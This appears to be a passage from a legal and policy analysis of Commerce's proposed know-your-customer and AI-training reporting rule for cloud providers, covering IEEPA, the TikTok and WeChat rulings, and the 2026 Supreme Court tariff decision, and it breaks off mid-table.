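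The danger may be greater outside Europe. Foreign resellers would keep files on their customers, and the resellers' governments could demand those files. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned of such demands and of attempts to steal the data. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave the example of people in repressive countries who use proxies and private networks to avoid surveillance. Commerce had said the rule would cover proxy services, so some of these people would have to identify themselves to a company in the country whose surveillance they were trying to avoid. Commerce could protect them by using its power to exempt particular types of account, but the same services are popular with hackers.

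### What providers know about AI training

Cloud providers told Commerce that they could not see enough of their customers' data to write the training reports. BSA explained that many providers deliberately limit their access to this data, and that their contracts often forbid them to look at it except in narrow circumstances.

Under Commerce's proposal, a provider would have to report only transactions it knew about, which partly answered objections to the reporting requirement. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to let providers rely on the customer's own certification.

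Feldgoise and Dohmen questioned the purpose of the reports. They pointed out that most recent language models can write code and so could help a hacker in some way. A model's abilities can also change during development, and the harm it does depends on how people use it afterward. Criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The researchers asked Commerce to explain why it wanted to monitor training when monitoring the use of finished models might catch more hackers.

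The most serious legal objection to the reports was based on the Stored Communications Act, not IEEPA. This federal privacy law generally forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public to give customer records to a government agency without legal process. The agency generally needs a subpoena for basic details such as a name and payment method, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. The proposed rule would have required providers to send many of the same details to Commerce without a subpoena or court order.

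The government could point to IEEPA, which lets the president require information from "any person". The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that such a general power cannot override a detailed privacy statute. The Stored Communications Act also allows disclosure with the customer's consent. Commerce could require providers to obtain that consent in their contracts, although a court might doubt that it is real when the customer has no alternative. The proposal did not mention the problem.

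This objection does not apply to ordinary customer files, as the Center for Democracy & Technology acknowledged. Providers would keep those files themselves, and investigators would still need legal process to obtain them.

### Checks on large purchases of computing power

Some researchers supported customer checks but wanted the AI part of the scheme to have a different target. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim a few months before the proposed rule, called for checks on customers who buy enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. The government would adjust the threshold over time, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. One advantage over controls on chip sales is that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, which an exporter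 cannot do once a chip has shipped.

Such checks could also support export controls. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* pointed out that Chinese companies may hide their identity or location when renting restricted chips, and that better customer checks would make this harder.

Feldgoise and Dohmen combined the two designs. They wanted Commerce to go ahead with identity checks for foreign customers generally, and to use a computing threshold only to identify large AI models. They wanted to delay reporting on those models until allies introduced similar requirements, because foreign developers might otherwise move to providers that did not have to report to the US government.

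BSA proposed a simpler version for AI. A foreign customer who gained access to a very large amount of computing power, perhaps the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations, would report directly to the US government. The provider would only check that the customer had done so. This would avoid the Stored Communications Act's restrictions on what providers disclose about their customers, since the Act does not stop customers from disclosing information about themselves. But Commerce would have to trust the customer's account of what it was doing.

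A threshold would make the scheme far smaller. Commerce's high estimate implies checks on about 1.8 million accounts a year, while only a few dozen models at most have probably passed 10^26 operations. But BSA admitted that a threshold would miss powerful smaller models and catch some customers who were not training AI at all. Feldgoise and Dohmen added that developers could split a training run among several providers so that none saw all of it.

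The smaller scheme would also do almost nothing about the problem that started the policy, because a hacker who rents one cheap server would never come near the threshold. It is the cheapest and easiest design to run, but it has the weakest connection to the 2015 emergency.

### The revocation of the 2023 order

BSA, the Chamber of Commerce and the signatories of the joint letter had all asked Commerce to separate the AI provisions from the rest of the rule. President Trump in effect did so on January 20, 2025, when he revoked the 2023 order along with dozens of other Biden orders. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. The cloud rule had never taken effect, so Commerce had no requirements to lift.

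Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so only the two parts of the rule that Commerce had drawn from Biden's order lost their stated basis.

| Part of the proposed rule | Order it came from | Authority after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on providers' own foreign customers | 2021 order | Unchanged |
| Exemptions for abuse-deterrence programs | 2021 order | Unchanged |
| Special measures | 2021 order | Unchanged |
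| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 2023 order | Stated basis gone, though the 2021 order may be enough |
| Reports on foreign AI training | 2023 order | Gone |

Commerce could make a fairly good case for basing the reseller checks on the 2021 order. That order calls for rules on the documents needed to verify a foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and someone who rents a server from a reseller is a sub-lessee in the ordinary sense. Its preamble also describes foreign resellers as part of the problem. The main counterargument is that the order's basic instruction covers people who obtain accounts from American providers, while a reseller's customer has an account with the reseller. Biden later wrote a separate provision for resellers, which suggests that his lawyers thought the 2021 order didn't cover them, or at least doubted that it did.

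The training reports are much harder to defend. The 2021 order does not mention AI, and its customer checks are meant to establish identities and keep records. It delegates IEEPA powers to the commerce secretary, but only to carry out the order. A report that a foreign company is training a large model does not help verify the company's identity.

The secretary could use the special measures to require reports of large training runs as a condition on an account. But the secretary would first have to find a pattern of malicious use by the customer, or a significant number of offenders in the customer's country. The measures could not replace a general reporting rule, because they would not cover a developer with no such record in a country with few offenders.

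A president who wanted the reports back could sign a new order under the same emergency. That would restore Commerce's delegated authority, but it would not resolve the doubts about whether AI training is closely enough connected to hacking. Commerce would probably also need a new proposal, since agencies must tell the public what legal authority they rely on. It could more easily finalize the identity checks alone, because courts generally let an agency adopt part of a proposal without the rest. Dropping the reports would also remove the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

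### Changes to the 2015 emergency

The surviving parts of the rule still depend on the emergency that President Obama declared in 2015. Two presidents amended the emergency's sanctions provisions in 2025, but neither ended the emergency.

In a cybersecurity order signed on January 16, four days before leaving office, Biden expanded the grounds for freezing property to cover ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, and certain attempts to gain unauthorized access to computers. On June 6, Trump narrowed the main criteria to cover only foreign persons. The White House said this would prevent officials from using the sanctions against domestic political opponents.

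Neither amendment changed the 2021 order. Biden's amendment slightly strengthens the case for customer checks because it shows that the government treats ransomware as part of the emergency. Many ransomware criminals have fewer resources than a state intelligence agency, so an identity check is more likely to stop them. Trump's amendment also fits the cloud scheme, which is aimed at foreign customers.

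The latest confirmed renewal was in March 2025, when Trump extended the emergency to April 1, 2026. Presidents had renewed it every year until then, so another renewal in 2026 is very likely. If the emergency lapsed, Commerce could no longer use it to issue the rule requiring customer checks.

### Whether the rule is still alive

As of late 2026, there is no known final rule and no known notice withdrawing the proposal. It is unclear from the public record whether anyone at Commerce is still working on it. A proposed rule does not expire by itself, so this one remains formally open, but it is probably best described as dormant because more than two and a half years have passed since the comment period closed.

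Commerce has no deadline for finishing the rule. It classified the proposal as significant, so it would have to send a final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before issuing it. That White House office reviews significant rules and publishes a list of those it has received.

American cloud providers therefore have no duty under either order to verify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips has a different legal basis.

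If Commerce revived the proposal, it would face a legal argument that had hardly come up in 2021. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and CCIA told Commerce in 2024 that IEEPA does not let it regulate dealings between Americans. They also argued that rules for services such as content delivery networks would indirectly regulate the flow of information across borders, which the statute forbids.

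## The TikTok and WeChat cases and the limits on emergency power over online services

In three cases, federal judges blocked President Trump from using IEEPA against two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat. In two of them, the judges did so because his restrictions would indirectly regulate the flow of information, the same objection that the two trade groups raised against the cloud rule four years later. Trump had tried, among other things, to stop American companies from hosting the apps, so these cases are the closest that courts have come to judging emergency powers over cloud services.

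### The August 2020 orders

On August 6, 2020, Trump signed one order against TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, and another against WeChat, which about 19 million people in the United States regularly used for messages, calls and payments. Both apps belonged to Chinese companies, TikTok to ByteDance and WeChat to Tencent. Trump found that the Chinese Communist Party could use the apps to collect Americans' data and spread disinformation. He relied on the emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology suppliers, and he left the Commerce Department to decide which transactions to ban.

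Commerce published its lists on September 18. For each app, it prohibited:

- distributing or updating the app through an app store;
- hosting it on the internet;
- providing content delivery services for it;
- arranging direct connections to carry its traffic;
- using its code or functions in other software.

The WeChat list also banned payments through the app. Much of the list overlaps with the 2024 cloud proposal, since companies commonly rent infrastructure as a service to host their apps, and Commerce said its cloud rule would cover content delivery networks.

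Commerce wrote that the bans applied only to "business-to-business transactions", so people would not break the law by opening the apps. But an app like TikTok cannot work without servers. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said publicly that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes".

### The WeChat ruling

WeChat's users won the first ruling on September 19, 2020, a day before their ban was due to start. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found "serious questions" about whether the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That standard is fairly low, but meeting it was enough for a temporary order because the users stood to lose much more than the government.

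The users had shown that many of them had no real substitute for WeChat. China blocks several Western apps, and many Chinese speakers in the United States could not manage with apps in English. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity that used WeChat to reach more than 400 people, most of whom were elderly or spoke little English. Beeler accepted that China's conduct raised serious security concerns but saw little evidence that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. The government could instead have taken a narrower step, such as keeping the app off its own devices.

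The users had less success with their IEEPA argument, which relied on the statute's exception for personal communications. Beeler could not conclude, on the record she had, that cutting off technical support for an app would prohibit such communications. An appeals panel refused on October 26 to suspend her order, according to the U.S. WeChat Users Alliance's *Ninth Circuit Denies Government’s Latest Attempt to Ban WeChat* (2020).

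### Why Congress protected information

IEEPA has had an exception for personal communications since 1977. Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988, after the government seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for those from Cuba. Until then, courts had usually upheld trade sanctions that hampered the exchange of publications, treating the harm to speech as a side effect of a commercial measure. Representative Howard Berman's 1988 amendment removed the power to regulate these materials even "indirectly".

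When Congress widened the exception in 1994, the lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to help "transactions and activities incident to the flow of information". That suggests they were concerned with the businesses that carry information as well as with books and films.

### The TikTok rulings

TikTok's own lawsuit produced two opinions. On September 27, hours before the app store ban was due to start, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked it in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). He compared TikTok to a news wire, which the statute explicitly protects, and noted that TikTok's users also share films, photographs and art.

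The government objected that this reading would leave the president unable to stop a foreign power from dominating the country's data services. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute.

Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos had brought a separate case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the whole list nationwide because it probably violated the exception for informational materials. She did not decide whether it also violated the exception for personal communications.

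On December 7, Nichols blocked the rest of the list in the second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* opinion (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He relied on both exceptions and on the ordinary administrative law rule that an agency must consider obvious alternatives. ByteDance was already negotiating a possible sale of TikTok's American business, and Commerce had not considered imposing the ban only if those talks failed.

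### Two readings of "indirectly"

Both judges concluded that Commerce had indirectly regulated information, but they used different tests, and the difference matters for the cloud rule.

Beetlestone looked at what the bans would do, however Commerce described its list. They would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with one another and with some 600 million people abroad. The government argued that only a measure's intended object should count, but she replied that Congress had rejected this view in 1988. She left room for measures whose effect on information is merely "tangential", a word she took from *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeals case. The plaintiff, who wanted to import political posters, had challenged restrictions that kept him from traveling to Cuba to arrange the imports. He lost because the restrictions were meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency and make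 a political statement, and the court accepted the government's view that travel was too remote from importing posters.

In his December opinion, Nichols agreed with the government that the object of the restrictions was decisive. But he determined that object from Trump's order and the memorandum Commerce had relied on, rather than from what the government's lawyers later told him. Those documents gave two goals, keeping Americans' data from China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of the United States. Both goals concerned protected material, because Commerce had described the data as including "text, images, video, and audio".

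Nichols used a newspaper to explain the difference. The government might not be regulating news if it shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs along with its papers, but it would be regulating news if it shut down the paper to stop Russian propaganda, even if it acted only against the paper's banks, ink suppliers or internet hosts.

Nichols also rejected a narrow reading of the exception for personal communications, which applies only if the message "does not involve a transfer of anything of value". The government argued that TikTok profits from its users' messages. Nichols answered that telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress plainly meant to protect. The test is whether the people communicating transfer something of value to each other. Commerce therefore could not avoid this exception by pointing out that customers pay for cloud servers.

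### An ordinary identity check

The government would have a good case for the identity checks under either test. A foreign customer that passes can publish whatever it likes, and the provider runs the same check on a newspaper as on a weather forecasting company. The 2021 order, which Trump signed six weeks after Nichols's December ruling, was written to catch hackers and does not mention propaganda. On Beetlestone's approach, the effect on most publishers would be a form to fill in and perhaps a short delay.

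A challenger could reply that IEEPA bars *regulating* information as well as prohibiting it. Both judges defined "regulate" broadly, as controlling something, and a rule that makes customers prove their identity before they can publish controls them to some degree. The lawmakers' 1994 explanation also helps the challenger, because renting a server is now a normal part of sending information abroad. But if every rule that affected a publisher's suppliers counted as regulating information, IEEPA could hardly apply to the internet at all, and neither judge read the law that broadly.

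Beetlestone distinguished the TikTok list from "generally applicable" laws, such as a ban on prostitution that officials enforce by closing a bookstore. The cloud checks look much more like a general law than like a list naming one app. But she was answering a First Amendment argument and did not hold that a general rule is automatically lawful under IEEPA.

The challenger might also use Nichols's reasoning against the government, because the 2015 emergency covers the theft of trade secrets and personal information, and a thief who sends stolen files abroad is literally exporting information. The government has a convincing answer: Congress amended IEEPA in 2014 to authorize sanctions for economic and industrial espionage in cyberspace. Nichols accepted that curbing cyber espionage is a permissible goal, but said the 2014 amendment did not remove the exception for informational materials.

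Two parts of the 2024 proposal carry more risk than the basic check:

- **Proxies and content delivery networks.** These services exist largely to carry other people's information. Nichols stressed in September that TikTok existed mainly to share protected material. An identity rule would also deter some dissidents from using a proxy at all, which is more than a tangential effect on their communications. Commerce could leave these services out at little legal cost, since they fit its definition of infrastructure as a service poorly anyway.
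- **Disinformation.** The proposal lists generating disinformation among the capabilities that could make an AI model reportable. A challenger could use that example to argue that one object of the training reports is to control information. Propaganda was one of the two goals that defeated the TikTok list, and Commerce would be safer deleting the word.

Training reports also raise the question of whether a finished AI model is informational material when its developer sends it abroad. Treasury's Iran sanctions rules exclude from the informational materials exemption anything that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a provider that rents out chips for training is arguably helping to create something new. A federal appeals court upheld that exclusion in 2011, reasoning that Congress wanted to protect mass-produced materials more than items made to order for one buyer.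 Nichols thought Treasury's wording went too far. Both the appeals court and the court in the Cuban poster case deferred to Treasury's interpretation, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so Commerce could not count on the same deference for a new interpretation about AI.

### Closing accounts and cutting off countries

The argument becomes harder for the government when a provider has to refuse or close an account. Suppose a foreign news site cannot verify one of its owners, and its American provider takes it offline. Nichols's drug-smuggling example favors the government, because the provider would be closing the account over the missing identity, not the news. The result under Beetlestone's test is harder to predict. A small site could probably move to a foreign host within days, which makes the effect of the closure easier to call tangential.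 If the account served a messaging app with millions of American users, a judge applying her test would see the closure as close to the TikTok ban.

A special measure against a whole jurisdiction comes even closer to the limits on emergency power. If the commerce secretary prohibited accounts for everyone in a country, American providers would have to drop its newspapers, film companies and chat services as well as its hackers. The government would argue that its only object was to stop hacking, and would cite the proposed rule's findings on malicious activity. That argument might succeed under Nichols's test. But his approach also gives great weight to the secretary's written determination, so one paragraph in it about the country's propaganda could undo the measure. The government's lawyers could not repair it by describing a narrower purpose in court.

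Under Beetlestone's test, such a ban would probably fail, at least as it applied to publishers, whatever the determination stated. When the government warned her that a ruling for the TikTok users would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she replied that Congress had created one. She said that asset freezes, the most familiar use of IEEPA, must also respect the exceptions.

Commerce would also have to consider milder measures. The 2021 order requires the secretary to do so before acting against a particular person, but not before acting against a jurisdiction. Nichols's ruling on the sale talks suggests that a court would expect it in both cases. The obvious alternatives to a countrywide ban are to attach conditions to accounts or to pursue offenders individually.

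The Justice Department's narrower rule on bulk data sales shows how an agency can avoid conflict with IEEPA's exceptions. In February 2024 President Biden relied on IEEPA and the 2019 emergency to order restrictions on selling Americans' bulk personal data to hostile countries, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains. The department's rule excludes personal communications and informational materials from its definition of sensitive data, according to *New U.S. Regulations Impose Significant Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*. A cloud provider would have difficulty applying such an exclusion because it ordinarily does not know what a customer keeps on a server. Commerce might do better to let publishers and messaging services request an exception when a special measure affects them.

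The First Amendment would remain a separate obstacle, mostly to the special measures. Foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke it, but American readers and users can, as WeChat's American users did. They would have a weak claim against an identity check that left a site online, but a much stronger one against a ban that cut off access to it.

### From emergency orders to a statute

No appeals court decided which test was right. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, and the parties then agreed to drop the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023). All four rulings were preliminary, so the judges were assessing only who would probably win (or, in Beeler's case, whether the users had a serious argument). Another court could disagree with all of them. Still, two judges rejected the claim that a ban on services between businesses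 cannot regulate information, and a cloud provider would cite their rulings.

Biden replaced the bans with case-by-case reviews of foreign technology, also under IEEPA. The Congressional Research Service thought the same exceptions would probably apply to these reviews and suggested this was one reason Commerce had blocked nothing by September 2023. Some members of Congress proposed giving the president power over such technology without these exceptions.

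In April 2024, Congress instead passed a law about apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The law barred American companies from distributing TikTok through their app stores or providing web hosting for it unless ByteDance sold the app, as HeinOnline's *The TikTok Ban Debate* (2025) explains. These were two of the main prohibitions that the courts had blocked in 2020. But the new law did not depend on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exceptions did not apply, and no president had to declare or renew an emergency.

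TikTok could still challenge the law under the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it as applied to TikTok on January 17, 2025. The Court relied on the government's interest in keeping China from collecting the personal data of about 170 million American users. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law. A statute requiring identity checks on foreign cloud customers would probably be easier to defend, since it would not force any service to close or change owners.

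## The 2026 tariff ruling and the legality of cloud customer checks

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. No court has ruled on customer checks for cloud companies, and none is likely to before Commerce issues a final rule, because until then companies have no requirement to obey or challenge. But the justices examined IEEPA's main grant of power almost word by word, and a judge hearing a case about the checks would start from their reading.

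### The tariffs and the lawsuits

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He responded to drug trafficking with tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese imports. He added a tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners to address the trade deficits. He changed the rates often, and the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

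Two small businesses brought *Learning Resources* in a federal district court in Washington. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, in *V.O.S. Selections*. The Supreme Court concluded that only the trade court could hear such claims. It therefore ordered the dismissal of *Learning Resources*, although the ruling carries that name, and held the tariffs unlawful in *V.O.S. Selections*.

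The government relied on two words in section 1702(a)(1)(B), which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. It argued that a tariff is a traditional way to regulate imports.

### What six justices agreed on

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the part that interprets the statute's text, and that part therefore binds lower courts.

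Roberts began by noting that IEEPA's long list of specific powers does not mention tariffs or duties. He wrote that to "regulate" ordinarily means to control or direct by rule, and that people do not usually think of this as including taxation. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax the trades it regulates. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

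The six justices also looked at the other verbs in the section. Each of the section's nine verbs authorizes a distinct action against foreign actors or Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and none involves raising revenue. Justice Elena Kagan, in a concurrence that Sotomayor and Jackson joined, counted 99 possible actions, because the nine verbs apply to 11 kinds of dealing in foreign property. She argued that setting an import quota or a quarantine is much like the other 98 actions, while setting a tariff differs because it collects money.

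Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He thought tariffs fell within the ordinary meaning of "regulate" and pointed out that an appeals court had upheld President Nixon's tariffs under the same wording two years before Congress passed IEEPA. He also found it odd that a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on them. Roberts answered that tariffs differ from the listed powers "in kind, not degree".

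The majority expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so lawyers and scholars have mostly treated the ruling as narrow. Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) concluded that it leaves the president's sanctions authority mostly untouched. Hillman, in *The Supreme Court Clipped Trump's Tariff Powers*, said the same of embargoes and asset freezes. An analysis in Lawfare went slightly further, suggesting that IEEPA does not seem to authorize any other kind of financial exaction.

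### The split over major questions

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when a great power is at stake. Roberts rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes because Congress writes them broadly to cover events it cannot foresee. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and added that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis.

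Kagan thought the major questions doctrine was unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result. Kavanaugh argued that it has no place in foreign affairs, where the Court had never applied it. The justices who used the doctrine disagreed about how it works. Gorsuch treated it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly when it gives away a major power. Barrett regarded it as part of reading a text in context and would accept less obvious clues that Congress had granted the power.

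Three justices applied the major questions doctrine to IEEPA, three saw no need for it, and three would exclude it from foreign affairs. Roberts limited his answer on foreign affairs to tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone, and left open whether the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A cloud provider could still invoke the doctrine, because earlier majorities adopted it in other contexts and lower courts must follow them, but it could not count on five votes to apply it to IEEPA.

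Only three justices supported the section of the tariff ruling that requires a statute to grant sweeping economic powers clearly. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that this section is not binding, though it may show how the justices will approach later cases. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* attributes the requirement to the Court and concludes that the ruling checks emergency government generally. It argues that a president could otherwise take over fields such as technology policy and financial privacy by calling them foreign affairs. That would be a promising precedent for cloud companies if the section were binding.

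### Fitting the checks to the nine verbs

The text that defeated the tariffs is fairly favorable to an identity check. A rule requiring a provider to verify a foreign customer before opening an account directs a transaction "by rule or restriction", in the words of the dictionary definition Roberts used. The provider is an American business engaged in foreign commerce, one of the two kinds of target he described. Providers would spend money on staff and software, but the check would raise no revenue for the Treasury. Civil penalties would go to the Treasury, but Congress authorized those separately in section 1705.

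The government could also revive an argument that failed for tariffs. IEEPA lets the president prohibit transactions, and it lets him act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". He could in principle ban American companies from renting servers to any foreigner and then license the customers who prove their identity. The power to do that would seem to include the power to require the proof directly. Roberts rejected this kind of reasoning for tariffs because a tax differs in kind from a prohibition. That objection does not apply to an identity check, which is a condition on the same transaction that the president could forbid.

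The phrase "direct and compel" helps the government less than it seems to. In Kagan's reading, each verb applies to one of the listed dealings in property, so the president can compel a transfer, as Carter did with Iran's bank deposits. But writing a customer identification program or training employees to spot forged passports is not itself a dealing in foreign property. The government would do better to defend these duties as conditions it sets when regulating cloud rentals.

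Challengers can also quote Roberts, who wrote that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissent suggested, the statute's other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". The word therefore has some limit, and a court might decide that it covers rules about transactions but not rules about how companies run their businesses. This argument is stronger against the annual certifications, the audits and the duty to supervise foreign resellers than against the customer check itself.

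Providers could also argue that when Congress wants identity checks it requires them explicitly, as it did for banks in 2001. The majority made a similar point about tariff statutes, but the argument is weaker here because agencies commonly require identification under a power to regulate, whereas no other statute uses "regulate" to mean "tax". The bank rule also covers every customer and needs no emergency, so Congress could not have relied on IEEPA for it.

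Past practice also supports the government, although the precedents are narrower than the cloud rule. Roberts gave two examples of accepted practice, a 2001 ban on diamond imports from a rebel movement in Sierra Leone and a 1995 ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. American companies had to carry out both. The Treasury's sanctions rules also require businesses to keep records of covered transactions and report the property they freeze. But those measures concern named countries, groups or people, while the cloud rule would apply to foreign customers in general. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data sales is a closer precedent because it regulates ordinary commercial deals, although it is limited to certain hostile countries and people connected to them.

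### The power to demand records

The rule's most specific support is the power in section 1702(a)(2) to demand records and reports. A provider required to keep a customer's name, payment details and connection log would be doing roughly what the section describes. In OpenJurist's text of the section, the power applies "before, during, or after" a transaction, so it also covers information collected while the customer is still signing up. A court would not need to infer this power from a general term, as it would have had to do to uphold the tariffs.

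The first of two gaps is that the text covers keeping records and furnishing information, but not checking whether the information is true. A provider can accurately record the name a customer gives even if that name is false. The duty to verify would therefore have to come from the power to regulate transactions.

The other is in the opening words, which let the president demand records "in exercising the authorities granted by paragraph (1)". This is no obstacle to identity checks on ordinary customers, since the check is itself an exercise of the power to regulate. A training report is harder to tie to that power, because the customer would need no permission to train and the provider would only be passing on information. The government would answer that "investigate" is among the authorities in paragraph (1), and that requiring reports about how foreign customers use American servers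 is a way to investigate. That is a reasonable reading, but the statute does not define "investigate", and a challenger would say that an investigation has a subject and that asking about every large training run in the hope of finding one is closer to surveillance.

### Whether a cloud account is foreign property

CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that its rule would go beyond property in which a foreigner has "any interest". Both quoted *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the 1981 case on the Iranian settlement.

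In the passage they quoted, the Court explained that IEEPA did not authorize the president to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, because a claim for money was not in itself a transaction involving Iranian property. The president could cancel the court orders that creditors had used to seize Iranian assets, because those orders did involve Iranian property.

A foreigner's cloud account is much more like the assets than the lawsuits. The provider owns the servers, but the customer has a contract to use them and usually keeps its own software and data there. The proposed rule defines an account as a "formal business relationship", wording that the Blockchain Association (2024) quoted to argue that its members fall outside the rule. The same wording makes it harder for a cloud provider to deny that the customer has a contract. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), a case about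 a charity accused of funding Hamas, a federal appeals court accepted that an interest need not be legally enforceable to count under IEEPA.

That court gave weight to the Treasury's broad definition of an interest. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves, so a challenger could ask a court to reconsider that definition. This would probably not help much, because Congress itself wrote "any interest" into the statute.

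The rule would apply as soon as someone fills in a sign-up form, before there is a contract. This timing is a better argument against it, but the statute covers the "acquisition" of property as well as its use, and people sign up to acquire the right to use a server. A president who could act only after an account was open could never stop a prohibited customer from getting one.

### Collecting information from Americans

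The trade groups have a stronger argument when the customer is American, because no foreigner ordinarily has an interest in the account. The provider would still have to establish that the customer was American.

The government would rely on the end of section 1702(a)(2), which allows it to require any other information necessary to enforce the president's powers. It could also compare the checks to ordinary sanctions. An asset freeze applies only to people on a list, but a bank can find them only by checking all its customers, including Americans, against that list. Companies have done this for decades, and it has not made the freezes unlawful.

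The comparison with sanctions is good but incomplete. With sanctions, the government forbids certain dealings and mostly leaves companies to decide how to avoid them. Under the proposed rule, Commerce would require providers to check their customers and could penalize a provider for a poor check even if every customer turned out to be American.

Much would then depend on the word "necessary". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed that a provider could presume a larger customer was American if it signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address, or said it was American. The coalition also wanted to exempt products sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. A challenger could present this as proof that Commerce does not need identity documents from Americans. Commerce would reply that a hacker could defeat the test by ticking a box or renting a relay in the United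 States. Both are right. A lighter check on people who claim to be American would make the rule safer in court but less effective against hackers who lie.

If the government lost on this point, a court could strike down only the requirements that concern American customers and leave the rest of the rule in place, although Commerce would have to explain how the rule could work without them.

### From a training run to the emergency

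Section 1701 lets the president use IEEPA only to "deal with" the threat over which he has declared an emergency. Hillman notes that the justices did not analyze this requirement, so they never decided whether tariffs on teddy bears and T-shirts could count as dealing with a fentanyl crisis.

In May 2025, the Court of International Trade held that "deal with" requires a direct link between a measure and the problem, as when a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. The drug tariffs failed this test because they only put pressure on foreign governments, which might then stop the drugs. The higher courts ruled on other grounds, so this reasoning does not bind judges elsewhere, but it is the most developed test available.

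Identity checks on server customers would probably meet the requirement that an emergency measure "deal with" the declared threat. Hackers abroad rent American servers anonymously, and the checks target that anonymity. They may not work very well, but a measure can deal with a threat without stopping it completely.

Training reports are harder to defend, because several uncertain steps separate a training run from a serious cyberattack and a report would not interrupt any of them. A report would help by telling officials where to look. The government could say that finding a threat is the first part of dealing with it, and that Congress listed "investigate" for that reason. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on which models the rule covered. The connection between the reports and cyberattacks would be closer if Commerce's technical conditions selected models with demonstrated hacking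 ability, but if size were the only test, a court could fairly conclude that the rule was really about foreign progress in AI.

In her concurrence, Kagan objected that reading tariffs into IEEPA would let a president escape all the limits in the statutes that do authorize tariffs, simply by identifying a foreign threat. A similar objection applies to the reports. The Stored Communications Act limits how the government obtains customer records, and a president could escape those limits if IEEPA let Commerce collect the records without a subpoena or court order. The comparison is not exact, since IEEPA expressly mentions reports and never mentions tariffs. Still, three justices who are skeptical of the major questions doctrine might find this argument persuasive.

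A pending tariff-related case, *Axle of Dearborn v. Department of Commerce*, raises the same kind of conflict. After the ruling, President Trump kept using IEEPA to suspend the duty exemption for imports worth up to $800. The challenger argues that IEEPA does not let him override the separate statute that provides for the exemption. The Congressional Research Service reported in February 2026 that the trade court had paused the case until the main tariff litigation ended. A ruling on whether IEEPA's general powers displace a more specific statute would help anyone litigating over training reports.

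### Whether the cloud rule is a major question

Roberts compared the tariffs with the sums at stake in earlier major questions cases. The cloud rule looks small by comparison, since Commerce's high estimate was $171.7 million a year, or about $1.7 billion over ten years.

| Measure | Sum the Court cited | Compared with ten years of the cloud rule |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA tariffs (2026) | $4 trillion in projected deficit reduction | About 2,300 times as much |
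| Student loan cancellation (2023) | $430 billion | About 250 times |
| Pandemic ban on evictions (2021) | Nearly $50 billion | About 29 times |
| Power plant emissions rule (2022) | "Billions of dollars in compliance costs" | Possibly of the same order |

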